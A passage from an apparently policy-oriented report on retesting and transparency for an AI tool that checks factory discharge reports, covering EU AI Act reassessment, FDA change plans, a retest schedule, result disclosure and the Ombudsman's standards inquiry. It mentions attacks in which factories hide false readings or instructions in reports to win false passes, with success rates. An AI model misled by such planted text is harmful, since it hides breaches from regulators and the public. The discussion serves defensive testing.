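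Replacing the model or rewriting its instructions can meet this definition, but a new attack or a lower discharge limit can't, because neither changes the system itself. Neither event automatically triggers a new assessment, though the provider must still keep the system appropriately secure throughout its life.

The definition is also partly circular, because the duty to reassess arises only if a new model affects compliance, and nobody knows whether it does until somebody tests it. A provider might write "periodic updates of the underlying model" into its first assessment and argue that every later update was planned. Expiry dates offer little protection. Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system to four years, but a provider's own declaration has no fixed end date.

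The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands more detail about planned updates to medical software. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a device. Under the FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, the plan should include a description of each planned modification, a protocol for developing and testing it against acceptance criteria set in advance, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer should not release it.

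The FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, whereas a provider that assesses itself under the AI Act approves its own plan. The FDA's approach would therefore prevent the vague plan for "periodic updates". But it suits a manufacturer that trains its own model better than an agency that rents one, because the agency can't describe what its supplier will change next. A test protocol written in advance also tends to become a fixed test, so a plan for a compliance tool should commit the provider to testing each update with new documents and a new round of attacks, rather than with a stored set of test reports.

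### A retesting schedule for the discharge model

The discharge model probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, so the agency would have to put a schedule like this one into its contract with the provider.

| Trigger | Retest | Until the tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or eight or more changed findings in the weekly check | All fixed tests and a full red-team evaluation | Keep the old version, or have staff read 20% of passed reports |
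| Changed instructions | Fixed tests on new reports, and 40 hours of attacks | Keep the old instructions |
| New file format | Hidden-text and extraction tests in that format, and 40 hours of attacks | Staff read all reports in that format |
| New limit or newly regulated substance | Corrected answer key, and tests with readings around the old and new limits | Staff check all reports the change could affect |
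| Newly published attack | The attack, adapted to 50 reports that show a breach, within five working days | Staff read 20% of passed reports |
| No other trigger | Fixed tests every three months, full red-team evaluation every 12 | The certificate lapses after 12 months |

The 12-month limit is a judgement. Attacking models keep improving, so a four-year certificate would probably still be valid after the evidence for it was out of date. The test of a published attack is deliberately quick and therefore rough. Even if the attack fails on all 50 reports, its true success rate on similar reports could be almost 6 per cent.

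Software can start some of these tests automatically. Forster and colleagues built a pipeline that reruns its evaluations whenever someone changes the model's source code or data. The schedule also includes the weekly check because the pipeline would not detect that a supplier had replaced a model on the supplier's own computers.

### Who should see the results

A factory that wants to contest a flag needs to know how often the tool's flags are wrong, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. In the earlier typo test, the discharge model classified 98.4 per cent of 1,000 reports correctly, but ten of the 54 reports it flagged were clean, so nearly one flag in five was wrong. A factory with a badly typed report could cite that error rate in an appeal.

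The AI Act gives such a factory little help, even where it applies. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested for, but not to tell the people the system is used to assess. Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but it does not mention test results.

Secrecy can also make a tool unlawful. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for signs of benefit and tax fraud. It declined to disclose the system's risk model, partly because people could adapt their behaviour to it. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI as a breach of the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

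The government's worry was reasonable, because if the agency published that hidden false readings succeed 40 per cent of the time and hidden instructions never do, it would show every factory which method to choose. Publishing working attacks would be even more dangerous, since any factory could copy them. Software companies can publish a flaw after they repair it, but a language model's weakness may have no complete repair. But a factory that rents the same model can find many weaknesses in private, so secrecy mainly hinders people who aren't trying to cheat.

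Several arrangements fall between full publication and secrecy. The agency could publish the rates of missed breaches and false flags, with the date, the version, the attackers' budget and the number of reports, but withhold the rates for each kind of attack. A court could let a factory's expert see the withheld rates under a duty of confidentiality. Testers could give working attacks to the provider at once and publish them 90 days later if a retest shows that the repair holds. That delay is common in software security, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI companies adopt the kind of explicit policies on reporting vulnerabilities that are already common in that field.

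False-flag rates should always be public, because they matter most to people who have done nothing wrong and are of little use to a factory seeking a false pass. The case for publishing missed-breach rates is less clear. Publishing a high rate might encourage cheating, but it would also show neighbours and legislators that the agency needs more inspectors.

### The Ombudswoman's request on AI standards

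Secrecy is harder to defend when writing the standards, since knowing who drafted a pass mark doesn't help anyone mislead a tool. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make this process more transparent. Anjinho investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't compel them to follow her suggestions.

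The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that large technology companies dominate the work of the committee that writes the AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts and to introduce transparency rules that would make the committee's minutes and working documents public. The Commission replied that, in a survey by one of the committee's own groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check either claim, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the affiliations and the Commission said it didn't hold them.

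The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It said that releasing preparatory documents before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the EU's Court of Justice had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

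The public enquiry may not correct a standard's flaws before publication. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that if the enquiry outcome is positive and the two bodies skip the formal vote, they will address the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, they could publish its acceptance criteria unchanged even if a critic shows during the enquiry that the criteria are too lax.

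The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. A regulation the Commission had proposed on 6 October may do more. It would make standard-setting more transparent and some standards free to read, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, so the first AI standards will probably be finished under the present rules.
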